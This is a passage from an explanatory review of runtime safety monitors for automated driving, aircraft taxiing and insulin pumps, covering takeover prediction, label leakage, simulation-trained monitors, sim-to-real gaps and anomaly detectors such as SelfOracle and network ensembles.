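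The undisturbed clips may also have been too easy to recognise. BMW's cars drove much more slowly before a disengagement than in the random clips, and the state model relied on this difference. In the undisturbed clips it classified correctly, the cars were on average almost twice as fast as in those it got wrong. Low speed can be a sign of trouble, but it also distinguishes a city street from a motorway. A monitor could do well seven seconds ahead just by recognising a busy street where disengagements are common. The type of street is relevant to risk, but an alarm based on it might stay on for most of a trip through town. A harder test would compare each disengagement with undisturbed driving at a similar speed on the same type of road.

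Kuhn also tested two earlier methods on the same clips. Neither learned from recorded failures. One checked for disagreement between two steering systems, and the other measured a network's uncertainty. Kuhn compared the methods using the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Chance level is 0.5, regardless of how common failures are. The earlier methods scored 0.58 and 0.64, against 0.85 for the state model and 0.92 for the best camera model. Training on failures clearly helped, but the comparison may overstate the benefit because only the trained models could use differences such as speed.

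### Hiding the driver's own actions

*BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from recordings of everyday trips by private drivers whose cars can steer and control their speed but need constant supervision. It contains 162 hours of driving by 150 people, who took over from the automation 1,793 times and switched it on 1,800 times. In 96% of these 3,593 transitions, openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, handled the steering, and the car's own adaptive cruise control handled the speed.

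A model receives five seconds of data and predicts whether the driver will take over within the next three seconds. The data can include video of the road and the cabin, radar, the type of road, and signals from the car and its driver. Wang and colleagues tested the models on drivers who did not appear in the training data.

Drivers usually take over by braking, steering or accelerating, which switches off the automation. A model that receives the brake signal can therefore appear to predict a takeover that has already begun. This is a form of leakage, in which the inputs contain the answer. To measure its effect, Wang and colleagues trained the same type of model, a large collection of decision trees, with three sets of inputs.

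| Inputs | What the model receives | AUPRC | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | All signals, including whether the automation is on | 0.520 | 0.120 |
| Leak-safe | No on/off signals or internal commands from the automation | 0.478 | 0.120 |
| Anticipation-safe | Also no braking, accelerating or steering input from the driver, and no data from the last second before the driver acts | 0.056 | 0.035 |

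The leak-safe test measures detection of takeovers, including those in progress, and the anticipation-safe test measures prediction before the driver acts. The score drops from 0.478 on the first test to 0.056 on the second, partly because the base rate is also lower. As a multiple of the base rate, it drops from 4 to 1.6. Adding the driver's posture, measured from cabin video, raised the scores to 0.514 and 0.070, or about 4.3 and 2 times the base rate.

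The stricter test also uses fewer takeovers, 92 instead of 217. It excludes those in which the driver's input began more than about two seconds before the automation switched off, because they have no permitted data within the three-second horizon. The two scores therefore come from partly different events, but a difference this large is hard to explain without the driver's actions.

Wang and colleagues tried to improve the predictions with up to a minute of earlier data, with video, and with a second model that had learned from the hidden signals. The scores stayed between 0.033 and 0.070. They conclude that the remaining signals probably contain little advance information, and suggest adding gaze or physiological measurements. Their main argument is that the models seem capable enough, because the same methods work well for detection. But the training data may also be too small. The anticipation-safe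 filter keeps about 40% of takeovers, which leaves roughly 500 for training, few for learning subtle patterns from video.

General-purpose models that can interpret images did poorly even at detection, where the best scored 0.202. The tests included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are well behind current models, and gave each model only three frames per camera.

The results look even worse when measured at a fixed rate of false alarms. At one false alarm per hour, the best detection model caught 28% of takeovers, while the best anticipation model caught 2 of 92 (about 2%). That limit is strict, since drivers in the test data took over about 13 times an hour, but the anticipation model still caught only two takeovers when allowed two false alarms per hour.

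Detection also varied widely by type of takeover. Wang and colleagues scored each takeover once, using the model's highest output before it. The AUPRC was 0.72 for takeovers that switched off only the automated steering, but 0.05 for those that switched off steering and speed control together, which left the driver with the whole task at once.

### The predictor built into openpilot

The driving model in openpilot already estimates the chance of a disengagement at several points in the near future. Wang and colleagues recovered these estimates from old logs and tested them on the leak-safe task. The estimates had an AUPRC of 0.293, compared with 0.771 for the decision trees on the same data. The base rate was 0.122.

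The logs covered only five test routes with 30 takeovers. Those routes were unusually easy for the trees, which scored 0.479 on the complete test set. The trees also received the driver's pedal and steering signals, so much of their lead may come from detecting takeovers already in progress. With those signals hidden, only three takeovers remained, and neither method was distinguishable from chance. The comparison is some evidence that openpilot's estimates are poor at detecting takeovers, but it doesn't show whether they give useful advance warning.

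### Why drivers take over

Drivers often take over for reasons unrelated to danger. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, sorted 16,446 takeovers from a separate collection of cars with similar automation. About 60% were turns, lane changes, or stops for red lights and other traffic controls, though the exact share is uncertain because a blind second review of 325 clips agreed with the original labels only 79% of the time. A monitor that observes the road has little chance of predicting takeovers that depend on the driver's destination, such as a turn onto the street where they live.

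Wang and Zhou then examined 6,206 takeovers during ordinary lane keeping or car following. In 65.6% of those where the driver braked or steered, the driver started doing so before the automation switched off. The median interval was only 0.08 seconds. Leakage in such cases may affect only the last moments before a takeover, but those moments are also the easiest to classify.

Wang and Zhou could predict takeovers better when they considered one specific danger, closing in on the vehicle ahead. They measured it as looming, the closing speed divided by the remaining gap. A car approaching another at 3 metres per second from 30 metres away has a looming value of 0.1 per second. They fitted a model of how people brake after taking over and used it to calculate how a person would have driven the preceding second. A takeover was more likely when looming rose further under the automation than in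 the model. Each extra 0.01 per second raised the odds of a disengagement in the next quarter of a second by about 20%.

This study did not use the driver's pedal and steering signals as predictors. The model's AUROC was 0.765, slightly above the 0.756 it would have reached without the comparison to human braking. At one threshold, it caught 48% of 308 disengagements and raised false alarms in 5.3% of the comparison episodes. It caught 29% of the 308 at least a second early. These early detections are better evidence because the car's speed in the final second may already reflect the driver's braking. Wang and Zhou warn that the 5.3% is not a false-alarm rate per hour of driving, since they selected the episodes for comparison.

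### Whether the results conflict

The studies give very different impressions of how predictable failures are, but they set their monitors different tasks.

| Study | Drivers | Event to predict | Share of positive cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hecker and colleagues | Human drivers, no automation in control | A driving network's error within 2 s | Not stated | Gain of 19% to 154% over regular intervals, with people driving 25% of the time |
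| Kuhn and colleagues | BMW safety drivers | A disengagement, up to 7 s ahead | 50% | About 85% recall, 20% false-positive rate |
| Wang and colleagues, anticipation | Private drivers | Any takeover within 3 s | 3.5% | AUPRC 0.056 |
| Wang and Zhou | Private drivers | A disengagement while closing on a vehicle | 16% | 48% recall, false alarms in 5.3% of comparison episodes |

The base rate explains much of the apparent conflict between the BMW results and BATON. At BATON's base rate of 3.5%, a monitor with 85% recall and a 20% false-positive rate would have a precision of only 13%. That is still almost four times the base rate, whereas the anticipation model's AUPRC is 1.6 times the base rate. The comparison is rough, because AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall, but it suggests that the base rate does not explain all of the difference.

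Leakage probably doesn't explain the BMW result at seven seconds, since few drivers would start to intervene that early. The kinds of event recorded are a better explanation. BMW's safety drivers intervened when a situation seemed too dangerous or complex, and the car disengaged when it violated a safety requirement. BATON counts a driver leaving the motorway the same as a driver avoiding a crash. BATON's uneventful moments also come from the same everyday trips as its takeovers, so a model gains less from recognising the type of trip.

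BATON therefore gives good evidence that these models, with these sensors, can't predict private drivers' takeovers without raising too many false alarms. It is much weaker evidence about whether they can recognize danger, because it does not record why each driver took over. If a monitor correctly warns about a cyclist the driver never notices, and the driver doesn't take over, BATON counts the warning as a false alarm. The benchmark also has no video of traffic beside or behind the car, where some hazards first appear. Its most useful lesson for developers is that a high score for predicting takeovers means little until they have hidden the driver's actions from the model and tested again, because those actions can leak the answer.

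For the delivery robot described earlier, the training data should end before the operator touches the controls and leave out any signal that the operator has just opened the robot's video feed, since operators may do that when they are about to intervene. Uneventful examples should come from the same streets and times of day as the takeovers, and the test should use streets and operators not in the training data. The developers should separate takeovers that prevented harm from those that only moved the robot somewhere convenient.

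Each of these steps leaves fewer examples. Wang and Zhou kept only 38% of their takeovers after removing planned manoeuvres and unclear cases, and most of those were not emergencies. Kuhn, who had access to BMW's research fleet, warns that projects with fewer vehicles may struggle to collect enough disengagements.

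## Training on simulated failures

Kuhn's disengagements took BMW's test cars six months to collect. In a simulator, developers can produce thousands of failures without endangering anyone, including crashes that no test driver would allow. They can also repeat a situation exactly with a different controller, which is impossible on a real road. Most projects follow roughly the same procedure:

1. Write a safety rule that a program can check, such as the limit on time spent outside the lane.
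2. Sample a context, for example a junction in light rain with a car 20 metres ahead.
3. Run the system in that context and record whether it breaks the rule.
4. Repeat many times, then fit a monitor that predicts violations from inputs the real system will have.

Researchers differ mainly in how they choose the next context to simulate and what form they give the monitor.

### Learning where a system can operate safely

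Cheng and colleagues point out that engineers often write down only part of a system's operational design domain and leave the rest implicit in the data they collected, though in principle they know the domain before anyone uses the system. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, by Hazem Torfah, Sanjit Seshia and colleagues, proposes learning the domain from simulations instead. Their framework treats the system as a black box, so developers only need to observe how it behaves and don't need access to the inside of its neural networks. The monitor receives a sequence of recent observations and predicts whether the system is about to leave its domain.

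*Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (Cluitmans, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, restates the framework's definition of the domain. A sequence of observations belongs to the domain if the system is certain to obey the safety rule for the next d steps. If d corresponds to two seconds, a car travelling at 30 km/h towards a parked one is inside the domain at a distance of 40 metres, because it covers only about 17 metres in that time. At 8 metres it is outside, unless its controller reliably brakes or steers around the parked car. The domain therefore depends on the system's behaviour as well as its surroundings.

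The monitor is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as "Is the obstacle within 15 metres?" and "Is the speed above 5 metres per second?" Each path ends in either an alarm or no alarm, so an engineer can read the tree and see why it raised an alarm. Developers fit a tree to labelled runs, then simulate more runs to find counterexamples, which are missed alarms and false alarms. They add these to the training data, fit the tree again, and repeat the process.

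Cluitmans tried a variation of this method on three simulated scenarios in which a car had to avoid a parked car and braked at every alarm. In simple scenarios, collisions were very rare and the number of alarms stayed stable. As the scenarios became more complex, the tree classifiers overfitted, learning accidental details of the training runs, and raised far too many alarms. This is only one student project with one type of classifier, but even its hardest scenario had just two vehicles, far fewer than a real street.

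Cluitmans measured safety by the share of runs with the monitor on that ended in a violation. This also counts runs in which a correct alarm came too late for braking to prevent the violation. False alarms are harder to count because once the car brakes, nobody can tell from that run whether it would have crashed. A team can find out by replaying the run with the monitor off, if the simulator can reproduce it exactly.

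### Estimating the risk of each controller

A decision tree of this kind gives a yes-or-no answer about one system. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues, who include Torfah and Seshia, instead give a car several controllers and estimate a risk for each one. They assume that controller c breaks the safety rule in context ξ with probability

P(violation | c, ξ) = σ(θ_c · ξ),

where ξ is a list of numbers describing the context, θ_c is a list of weights for that controller, and σ is the logistic function from the rain example. The monitor picks the controller with the lowest risk, or the fallback controller if even that risk is too high.

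Consider a car with two controllers, one trained in clear weather and one in heavy rain. Their invented weights are:

| Controller | Starting value | Heavy rain | Junction | Car within 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-weather | −3.0 | +2.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Rain | −2.0 | −0.5 | +0.6 | +0.7 |

Adding the starting value and the weights that apply gives z, and with a tolerance of 0.20 the monitor chooses as follows:

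| Context | Risk, clear-weather controller | Risk, rain controller | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, straight road, no car near | 0.05 | 0.12 | Clear-weather controller |
| Heavy rain, junction, no car near | 0.50 | 0.13 | Rain controller |
| Heavy rain, junction, car within 10 m | 0.55 | 0.23 | Fallback controller |

A more common way to use several networks is to average their outputs, which can be worse than using just one. Suppose that at the wet junction the rain controller correctly estimates that the car is 0.4 metres left of the lane's centre, while the clear-weather controller wrongly estimates that it is 0.6 metres to the right. The average is 0.1 metres to the right, so the car steers further left, away from the centre.

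### Choosing what to simulate next

In the larger of their two experiments, Luque-Cerpa and colleagues had 15 controllers and 700 contexts, which makes 10,500 combinations, and a limit of 1,000 simulated drives. More than 90% of the combinations were therefore never simulated. The logistic formula makes this workable because it uses the same weights across contexts, so a drive in heavy rain on a straight road also helps to estimate the rain weight at junctions. However, the formula assumes that rain shifts z by the same amount everywhere, which is wrong if a network works in rain and at junctions but fails at junctions in the rain. Designers can relax this assumption by adding combined features, or by having a neural network compute the features first.

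The drives must also be informative. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues treat the problem as a contextual bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options whose payoffs depend on the context, and observes only the payoff of the option it chose. Here the options are controllers, and the payoff is a drive without a violation. A simulated crash does no harm, so the algorithm can focus entirely on learning, whereas one that recommends products must also limit bad recommendations while it learns.

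In each round it selects the controller and context with the greatest uncertainty, simulates 300 steps, and records whether the car broke the rule. In the experiments it refitted the weights after every 25 drives. The measure of uncertainty is

u = √(ξᵀ H_c⁻¹ ξ), where H_c is the sum of p(1 − p) ξξᵀ over the controller's past drives

and p is the estimated risk on each of those drives. The matrix H_c records how much the past drives have revealed about each weight. In the simplest case, where every context has a weight of its own, u is 1 divided by the square root of the sum of p(1 − p) over past drives in that context. Suppose a controller has made 20 drives in dry weather at a risk of 0.10, and 2 drives in heavy rain at a risk of 0.30. The sums are 20 × 0.09 = 1.8 and 2 × 0.21 = 0.42, so u is 0.75 for dry weather and 1.54 for rain. The algorithm simulates another drive in the rain. (The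 paper's verbal explanation links a large H_c to high uncertainty, but the formula uses the inverse, so a large H_c means low uncertainty.)

To test whether this selection helps, Luque-Cerpa and colleagues trained two identical neural-network monitors on equal numbers of drives, one on selected drives and one on random drives. The two did about equally well on a simple steering task, but in traffic the monitor trained on random drives switched to the fallback controller needlessly much more often. A monitor can make a car look safer by rarely letting the main controllers drive. At one setting, the monitor trained on random drives kept more drives free of violations than the logistic monitor did, but about 47% of cases were needless switches, compared with 0% for the logistic monitor.

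### The regret bound

Regret is how much worse the monitor's choice is than the best available choice. If it picks a controller with a risk of 0.18 when another has a risk of 0.13, the regret in that context is 0.05. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues prove a bound on the largest regret over all contexts. After T simulated drives, with high probability, it is at most

constant × log T / √T.

Going from 1,000 to 4,000 drives therefore reduces the bound by about 40%. The proof assumes that the true risks follow the logistic formula, that the weights and context values stay within fixed limits, and that the algorithm always selects the most uncertain combination. The proof does not cover the neural-network monitors.

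The constant in the bound grows with the number of controllers and context variables, and with the square root of κ, the largest value of 1/(p(1 − p)) across the failure risks p. If every risk is near 0.5, κ is about 4. If some risk is as low as 0.001, κ is about 1,000 and the bound is roughly 16 times larger, ignoring logarithms. The guarantee is therefore weakest for controllers that rarely fail, the only kind that should be used on public roads. The proof also leaves part of the constant unspecified, so a developer can't use the bound to calculate how many drives are enough.

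Low regret means only that the monitor chose well among the available controllers. If all of them fail half the time in some context, the regret there is zero whichever one the monitor picks. Only the fallback controller can help in that case, and the monitor will switch to it only if its risk estimates are accurate.

### Results in two driving scenarios

In the first scenario, a car had to stay in its lane on city streets with another car ahead. The 140 contexts combined 14 settings for weather and time of day, the presence or absence of an intersection, and 5 ranges of distance to the other car. The second scenario added pedestrians and more traffic, and the controllers had to choose the speed as well as the steering. Adding 5 ranges of distance to the nearest pedestrian brought the number of contexts to 700. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues tested each method on 500 simulated drives and measured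 the share without a violation.

The monitor helped most when each of the 15 controllers was trained in one narrow context and the test used those same contexts. Averaging their outputs led to violations in more than half of the steering drives and almost 90% of the traffic drives. Choosing one controller at a time raised the share of safe drives by around 30% (probably percentage points), even without the fallback controller. With the fallback controller and a tolerance of up to 30% needless switches, that share reached 80% for steering and 70% in traffic. The experiment was meant to compare ways of combining weak controllers, and these figures are far too low for a real car.

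The same specialists did badly when the test included contexts that none of them had trained for. Without the fallback controller, every method failed on more than half of the drives. A mixture of experts, a neural network that learns how much weight to give each controller in each context, did slightly better than the monitor at steering and equally well in traffic. The monitor did better than the mixture of experts once it could use the fallback controller, with needless switches limited to 5%. The fallback is a useful feature of the monitor, but the mixture of experts didn't have one, so this result isn't a fair test of which method chooses controllers better.

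Simple averaging did slightly better than the monitor at steering when every controller had trained on the full range of contexts, unless the monitor was allowed to make 10% or more needless switches to the fallback controller. Choosing by context can't help much if all the controllers have the same strengths. In traffic, however, the monitor did better than averaging after the controllers received more training data, apparently because they had developed different strengths by chance. A team should therefore measure how much its controllers differ across contexts before building a monitor to choose between them.

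With 15 broadly trained controllers instead of one, the share of safe steering drives rose by only 3%, but false alarms, or needless switches, became much less common because the monitor could more often find a controller it rated as safe.

The confusion between heavy rain at noon and heavy rain at sunset came from a smaller test with four controllers. The share of safe drives levelled off at around 80% after about 200 simulated drives. The probability of picking the intended controller still varied between 0.5 and 1.0, but this did little harm.

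### Forecasting a safety measure

The monitor of Luque-Cerpa and colleagues uses only the present context, so it can't distinguish a car drifting out of its lane from one returning to the centre if the weather, road and distances are the same. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) uses the recent past to forecast how close the system will come to a violation.

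Their main example is an aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to follow the centreline while taxiing. The safety rule allows a distance of up to 5 metres from the line, so the safety measure is

y = |distance from the centreline| − 5 metres,

and a value of zero or more is a violation. A forecasting network receives the last nine seconds of y, the camera network's outputs over the same period, and the conditions of the run, such as cloud cover and time of day. It predicts a range of possible values of y for each of the next three seconds, which Sharifi and colleagues take as the minimum time a person needs to take over. Suppose the median forecast peaks at −0.8 metres, but the forecast puts a 5% chance on values above +0.3. A monitor that uses the median stays silent, while one that uses the 95th percentile raises an alarm.

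Sharifi and colleagues simulated 1,996 runs and compared four forecasting networks. The best was a temporal fusion transformer, which can combine fixed conditions with changing measurements. Its results show the effect of a more cautious percentile:

| Safety rule | Percentile of the forecast | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 m of the centreline | 50th | 0.993 | 0.985 |
| Within 5 m of the centreline | 99.5th | 0.924 | 1.000 |
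| Heading within 5° of the centreline | 50th | 0.804 | 0.618 |
| Heading within 5° of the centreline | 99.5th | 0.308 | 0.932 |

The monitor's nearly perfect results for distance came on an easy task. In many runs the aircraft mistook a parallel line more than 5 metres away for the centreline and kept following it, so the monitor often had to predict only that an existing violation would continue. The published counts imply that well over half of the test moments were violations. The heading rule is the better test because the aircraft broke it less often.

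The test data also came from the last fifth of the same runs whose earlier parts trained the forecaster. The results therefore show that the monitor can predict how a familiar run will continue, which is easier than predicting a new one. The monitor also needs the aircraft's true distance from the centreline as an input. Sharifi and colleagues suggest obtaining it from GPS, which would have to be accurate to well under 5 metres and keep working when the camera network fails.

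Another test of the method used a simulated car, with only 175 episodes averaging 17.5 seconds. At the 99.5th percentile, the same type of network caught 98.5% of violations. Its counts of misses and false alarms imply a precision of about 60%.

### Hidden states and ranges of probability

A forecaster learns directly from recorded measurements, whereas the method in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) first learns a model of how the system and its surroundings change, then calculates the risk from that model. It uses a hidden Markov model, in which the situation moves between states with certain probabilities and the monitor receives only noisy observations of it. For a plane about to land, the states could include the true positions of vehicles near the runway, and the observations could be the positions that the plane's camera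 reports.

Simulated runs give only estimates of the probabilities, so the model stores a range for each one. Suppose the range for a truck entering the runway starts at 5% to 95% and is weighted as 10 observations. The truck then enters in 18 of 90 simulated cases. The new limits are (10 × 0.05 + 18)/100 = 18.5% and (10 × 0.95 + 18)/100 = 27.5%. If new data contradict the existing range, the method gives the old data less weight, so the range adjusts faster.

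The monitor reports the highest risk consistent with all the ranges. The ranges stay wide for situations that simulations have rarely reached, so the monitor errs towards an alarm there. The learning procedure searches for observation sequences whose highest and lowest possible risks are far apart, then simulates more runs around them. Like the method of Luque-Cerpa and colleagues, it concentrates simulations where they should reduce uncertainty most. In one test with two robots, the procedure explored about two thirds as many states as a version without this targeting and produced an equally good monitor.

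Skurka and colleagues compared their monitors with an ideal monitor that knew the true probabilities. In one robot test, a hidden Markov model with single probabilities underestimated the risk for almost half of the observation sequences, while the version with probability ranges almost never did. On nearly all the benchmarks, the range version missed less than the ideal monitor did, with only slightly more false alarms. Two monitors that learned from the data without a model of the system were less accurate.

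These tests favoured the method, because the simulated systems were themselves hidden Markov models. The ranges are guaranteed to converge on the true probabilities only if the developers know every state and every possible transition. When Skurka and colleagues hid some of the variables, the guarantee no longer applied, and in a test based on snakes and ladders the monitor sometimes underestimated the risk. The method also worked less well on large systems. On the two largest landing benchmarks, all the learned monitors were far from the ideal one, and the main results omit the larger benchmark because it did not finish within 12 hours. That benchmark had 21,520 states, far fewer than a model of a city street would need.

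### Written rules with learned thresholds

Alternatively, experts can write the form of each rule, leaving only the numbers to be learned from simulated failures. This approach suits an artificial pancreas, which measures a diabetic person's glucose and adjusts an insulin pump, because doctors understand the main dangers well. One rule might be that reducing the dose is unsafe if glucose is high and rising and the insulin still active in the body is below a threshold β. The right value of β differs between patients.

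In *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021), Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues wrote such rules and fitted the thresholds to each patient using data from runs with faults. In simulations of two artificial pancreas systems, their monitors' F1 scores were up to 1.4 times those of the comparison monitors. Responding to the alarms prevented the hazard in 54% of cases. Even a correct alarm may come too late, because a pump can't remove insulin it has already injected.

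The rules are in signal temporal logic, a notation for describing how measurements change over time, such as "glucose stays above 180 for half an hour". Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues learn short formulas in this notation from data, for cases where the system can't measure the variables in the safety rule during operation. A doctor or engineer can check a short formula line by line, which is much harder with a forecasting network. But if no expert wrote a rule about a blocked insulin tube, more simulations of blocked tubes will adjust the thresholds in the existing rules but won't add the missing one.

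### The gap between simulation and the world

The results for all these monitors come from simulations, so they don't show how well a monitor trained this way works on a real car, aircraft or patient. Differences between a simulator and the real world cause several kinds of error, and a team would need different checks to detect them.

The conditions that cause a network to make errors in simulation may differ from those that do so on real roads. Real rain leaves drops on the lens and reflections on the road, which a simulator may draw badly or not at all. A controller could then drive safely in simulated rain but not in real rain, and the monitor would have learned too small a weight for rain. The team can test for this without letting the controller drive, by running it on recordings of real journeys and measuring the error in its estimates of lane position. If heavy rain doubles the error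 in simulation but increases it tenfold on the recordings, the monitor's risk estimates for rain are probably too low.

Simulated training data may omit some contexts entirely. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues used 14 settings, which combine seven kinds of weather with noon or sunset but include no night, fog or snow. In their steering scenario, the car ahead always moved at a constant speed, so the data include no sudden braking. A logistic monitor still produces a risk score at night, because the software has to describe the night using the existing settings. The team should log how often real conditions have no match in the simulator, and send these cases to the monitor as "unknown".

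The simulator's mix of contexts also affects any average. Six of the 14 settings include falling rain, so if settings are chosen at random, about 43% of drives are in the rain. Suppose a monitor has a false-positive rate of 5% in dry weather and 30% in rain. The same monitor would have an average false-positive rate of about 16% in the simulator, but only 7% in a city where it rains 8% of the time. The team can correct the average by reporting results for each context and weighting them by how often that context occurs on the real route.

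The team can test how much the monitor relies on the simulator's exact distances and positions by running it twice on the same real recordings, once with the car's own estimates and once with estimates corrected by hand. If many alarms differ between the two runs, the monitor depends on more precise inputs than the car can provide. Adding errors to the simulated inputs and retraining may help, as long as those errors resemble the real ones. For example, losing sight of pedestrians at dusk is a different kind of error from misjudging every distance by 5%.

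The most direct check is to run the monitor silently on the real system and compare its risk estimates with what happens. Crashes are too rare for this, so the team would need a milder event that the simulator also records, such as briefly leaving the lane. If the monitor assigns a 2% risk to each of 2,000 separate stretches of road, about 40 should contain such an event. If 90 do, that would be strong evidence that lane departures are too rare in the simulator, and sorting the 90 by context might show which conditions it gets wrong. A count of 40 would be reassuring about lane-keeping but little evidence about collisions, which may have different causes.

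Real near misses can reveal causes that nobody thought to simulate. The team can rebuild each one in the simulator and run the same controller. If the simulated car passes safely every time, the simulation is probably missing something that mattered on the road, such as a patch of glare or a cyclist who hesitated. Until the team finds and adds it, training on more simulated drives will only make the monitor more confident in what it has wrongly learned about the situation.

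## Learning what is normal and flagging departures from it

A monitor trained on recorded takeovers and simulated crashes learns only about the kinds of failure in its data. Developers can instead train a model on uneventful operation, with no examples of failure. The monitor then measures how badly each new situation fits the model and raises an alarm when the fit is bad enough. Uneventful data is easy to collect, and such a monitor might detect a problem that nobody thought to simulate. However, the approach assumes that unusual situations are dangerous and ordinary ones are safe, which is often wrong.

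### Rebuilding the camera image

Much of the later work builds on SelfOracle, a monitor for simulated cars that steer by camera. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained it as follows:

1. Drive the car by hand in sunny weather and record the camera images. They collected 124,638 images from three tracks.
2. Train an autoencoder, the kind of network that ILeSiA uses to compress images, to rebuild these images.
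3. Calculate the reconstruction error e of each image, which is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixel values.
4. Fit a Gamma distribution to the errors. This is a curve for quantities that are always positive and occasionally much larger than average.
5. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate ε, and set the threshold θ so that a share ε of the fitted curve lies above it.

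In one fit, the Gamma distribution had a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, so the average error was 15/392, or about 0.038. Accepting false alarms on 5% of normal images puts the threshold at about 0.056, and accepting 1% puts it at about 0.065.

While the car drives, SelfOracle compares the average of the last few errors with the threshold, so that one odd frame doesn't trigger an alarm. Suppose it averages the errors from five frames and the threshold is 0.065. Four errors of 0.04 followed by one of 0.12 average 0.056, so the monitor raises no alarm. If heavy rain then keeps the error at 0.12, the average passes the threshold on the next frame.

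SelfOracle never receives the steering commands. It can predict failures only because its autoencoder and the driving network learned from similar images, so an image that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly may also be one that the driving network handles poorly.

### How well SelfOracle predicted failures

Stocco and Calzana tested SelfOracle in 72 simulations, one for each combination of three driving networks, three tracks and eight conditions. One condition was the sunny weather of the training data. The others added rain, snow, fog or a day-night cycle, or combined the cycle with one kind of bad weather. A failure was a collision or leaving the road. They counted a failure as predicted only if SelfOracle raised an alarm during a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the failure.

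| Accepted false-alarm rate | Failures predicted | False alarms, sunny weather | False alarms, altered conditions | Precision, altered conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 28% |
| 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 32% |

The paper's introduction reports that SelfOracle predicted 77% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal driving, but the detailed results don't support that combination. The monitor predicted 77% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 4.6%, and only 56% at a stricter threshold with a rate of 0.2%. These rates are per three-second window, and an hour contains 1,200 windows, so a rate of 4.6% would mean roughly 55 false alarms an hour in perfect weather, compared with two or three at 0.2%.

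The claim that SelfOracle predicts failures up to six seconds ahead should also be treated with caution. Its AUPRC hardly fell when Stocco and Calzana required alarms to come about six seconds before the failure instead of just before it. They found this surprising and warn that it may be due to their tracks, where the bad weather builds up gradually. SelfOracle may only have recognised weather in which the car was likely to leave the road eventually. Kuhn's monitor may have had a similar advantage if it recognised busy streets.

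The fitted curve controls false alarms on normal images, but it can't guarantee that the monitor catches failures, because the training data contains none. Stocco and Calzana also tried a network that predicts each image from the preceding ones. Its AUPRC was slightly higher than the best autoencoder's (0.329 against 0.320), but it caught only 10% of failures at the 5% setting. It raised no false alarms in sunny weather, so its threshold was much too high. Without failures to test on, a developer would not have noticed the problem.

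### Checking the driving network instead

An autoencoder can't detect a badly trained driving network if the images look normal, so later monitors examine the driving network itself. ThirdEye uses attention maps, which show how strongly each part of an image influenced the network's steering. Its best version tracks how these maps change during the drive.

Uncertainty estimates are another option. A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained on the same images from different random starting points, and it measures uncertainty by how much their outputs differ. If five networks predict steering angles of 1.8°, 1.9°, 2.0°, 2.1° and 2.2° on a sunny bend, the standard deviation is 0.14°. If they predict −6°, −2°, 1°, 3° and 9° in snow, the standard deviation rises to 5°. Monte Carlo dropout gets a spread of predictions from a single network by running it repeatedly with different random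 parts switched off.

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared these methods with SelfOracle on 265 failures in the same simulator. Some failures happened in extreme or milder bad weather, and others happened in ordinary sunshine because the dataset's creators had deliberately used faulty driving networks. The table gives the share of failures each method caught, averaged over alarms one, two and three seconds before the failure.

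| Method | Extreme weather | Milder bad weather | Faulty network, sunshine | Overall precision | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 95% | 84% | 57% | 60% | 12.8 ms |
| ThirdEye | 94% | 75% | 95% | 24% | Over 100 times the small ensemble's |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 96% | 83% | 95% | 37% | 13.6 ms |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 100% | 89% | 92% | 78% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 100% | 90% | 93% | 96% | 17.7 ms |

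SelfOracle did well in extreme weather, which changes the whole image. It did much worse when a faulty network was driving in sunshine, where it caught only 41% of failures three seconds ahead. ThirdEye caught almost all of them, but about three quarters of its alarms were false. The ensembles did best overall, and even an ensemble of five networks outperformed both older methods and ran faster.

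The comparison probably makes all the methods look better than they are, because Grewal and colleagues report each one at the threshold that worked best on these same failures. They also describe the false alarms inconsistently. According to their methods section, the false alarms come from sunny drives with a properly working driving network, but the results section describes precision as measured in abnormal conditions. If the methods section is right, we can infer little from the ensemble's 96% precision about how often it would raise an alarm in light rain that the car could handle.

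The ensemble may have detected faulty networks only indirectly. Grewal and colleagues trained new, sound networks for their ensembles and apparently ran them on images recorded while a faulty network was driving, so the ensemble couldn't detect the fault itself. It probably reacted once the car had drifted to a part of the road that was rare in the sound networks' training data. Such a warning is still useful, but it comes only after the car has started to go wrong. An ensemble can also miss a failure if all its networks learned the same mistake from the same data.

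### Learning which objects belong together

None of these monitors represents the objects in a scene or how they relate. They can miss a contextual anomaly such as the fallen tree described earlier, in which every object is familiar and only the combination is wrong. Acharya, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues*, built a model for this problem. It represents an image as a graph, with a node for each object and links between them, and predicts what each object is in two ways. One prediction uses the object's appearance. The other uses its surroundings, including the types, positions and sizes of the objects nearby. The model flags an object if the predictions disagree, which it measures with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

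D = Σ p ln(p/q),

where p and q are the probabilities that the two predictions give to each type of object.

Suppose there are only two types of object, elephants and chairs, and the picture shows an elephant in a living room. The object's appearance gives a 95% chance that it is an elephant, but the surrounding sofa and television give only a 2% chance, so D is about 3.5. For a chair, appearance gives 95% and context gives 90%, so D is only about 0.02.

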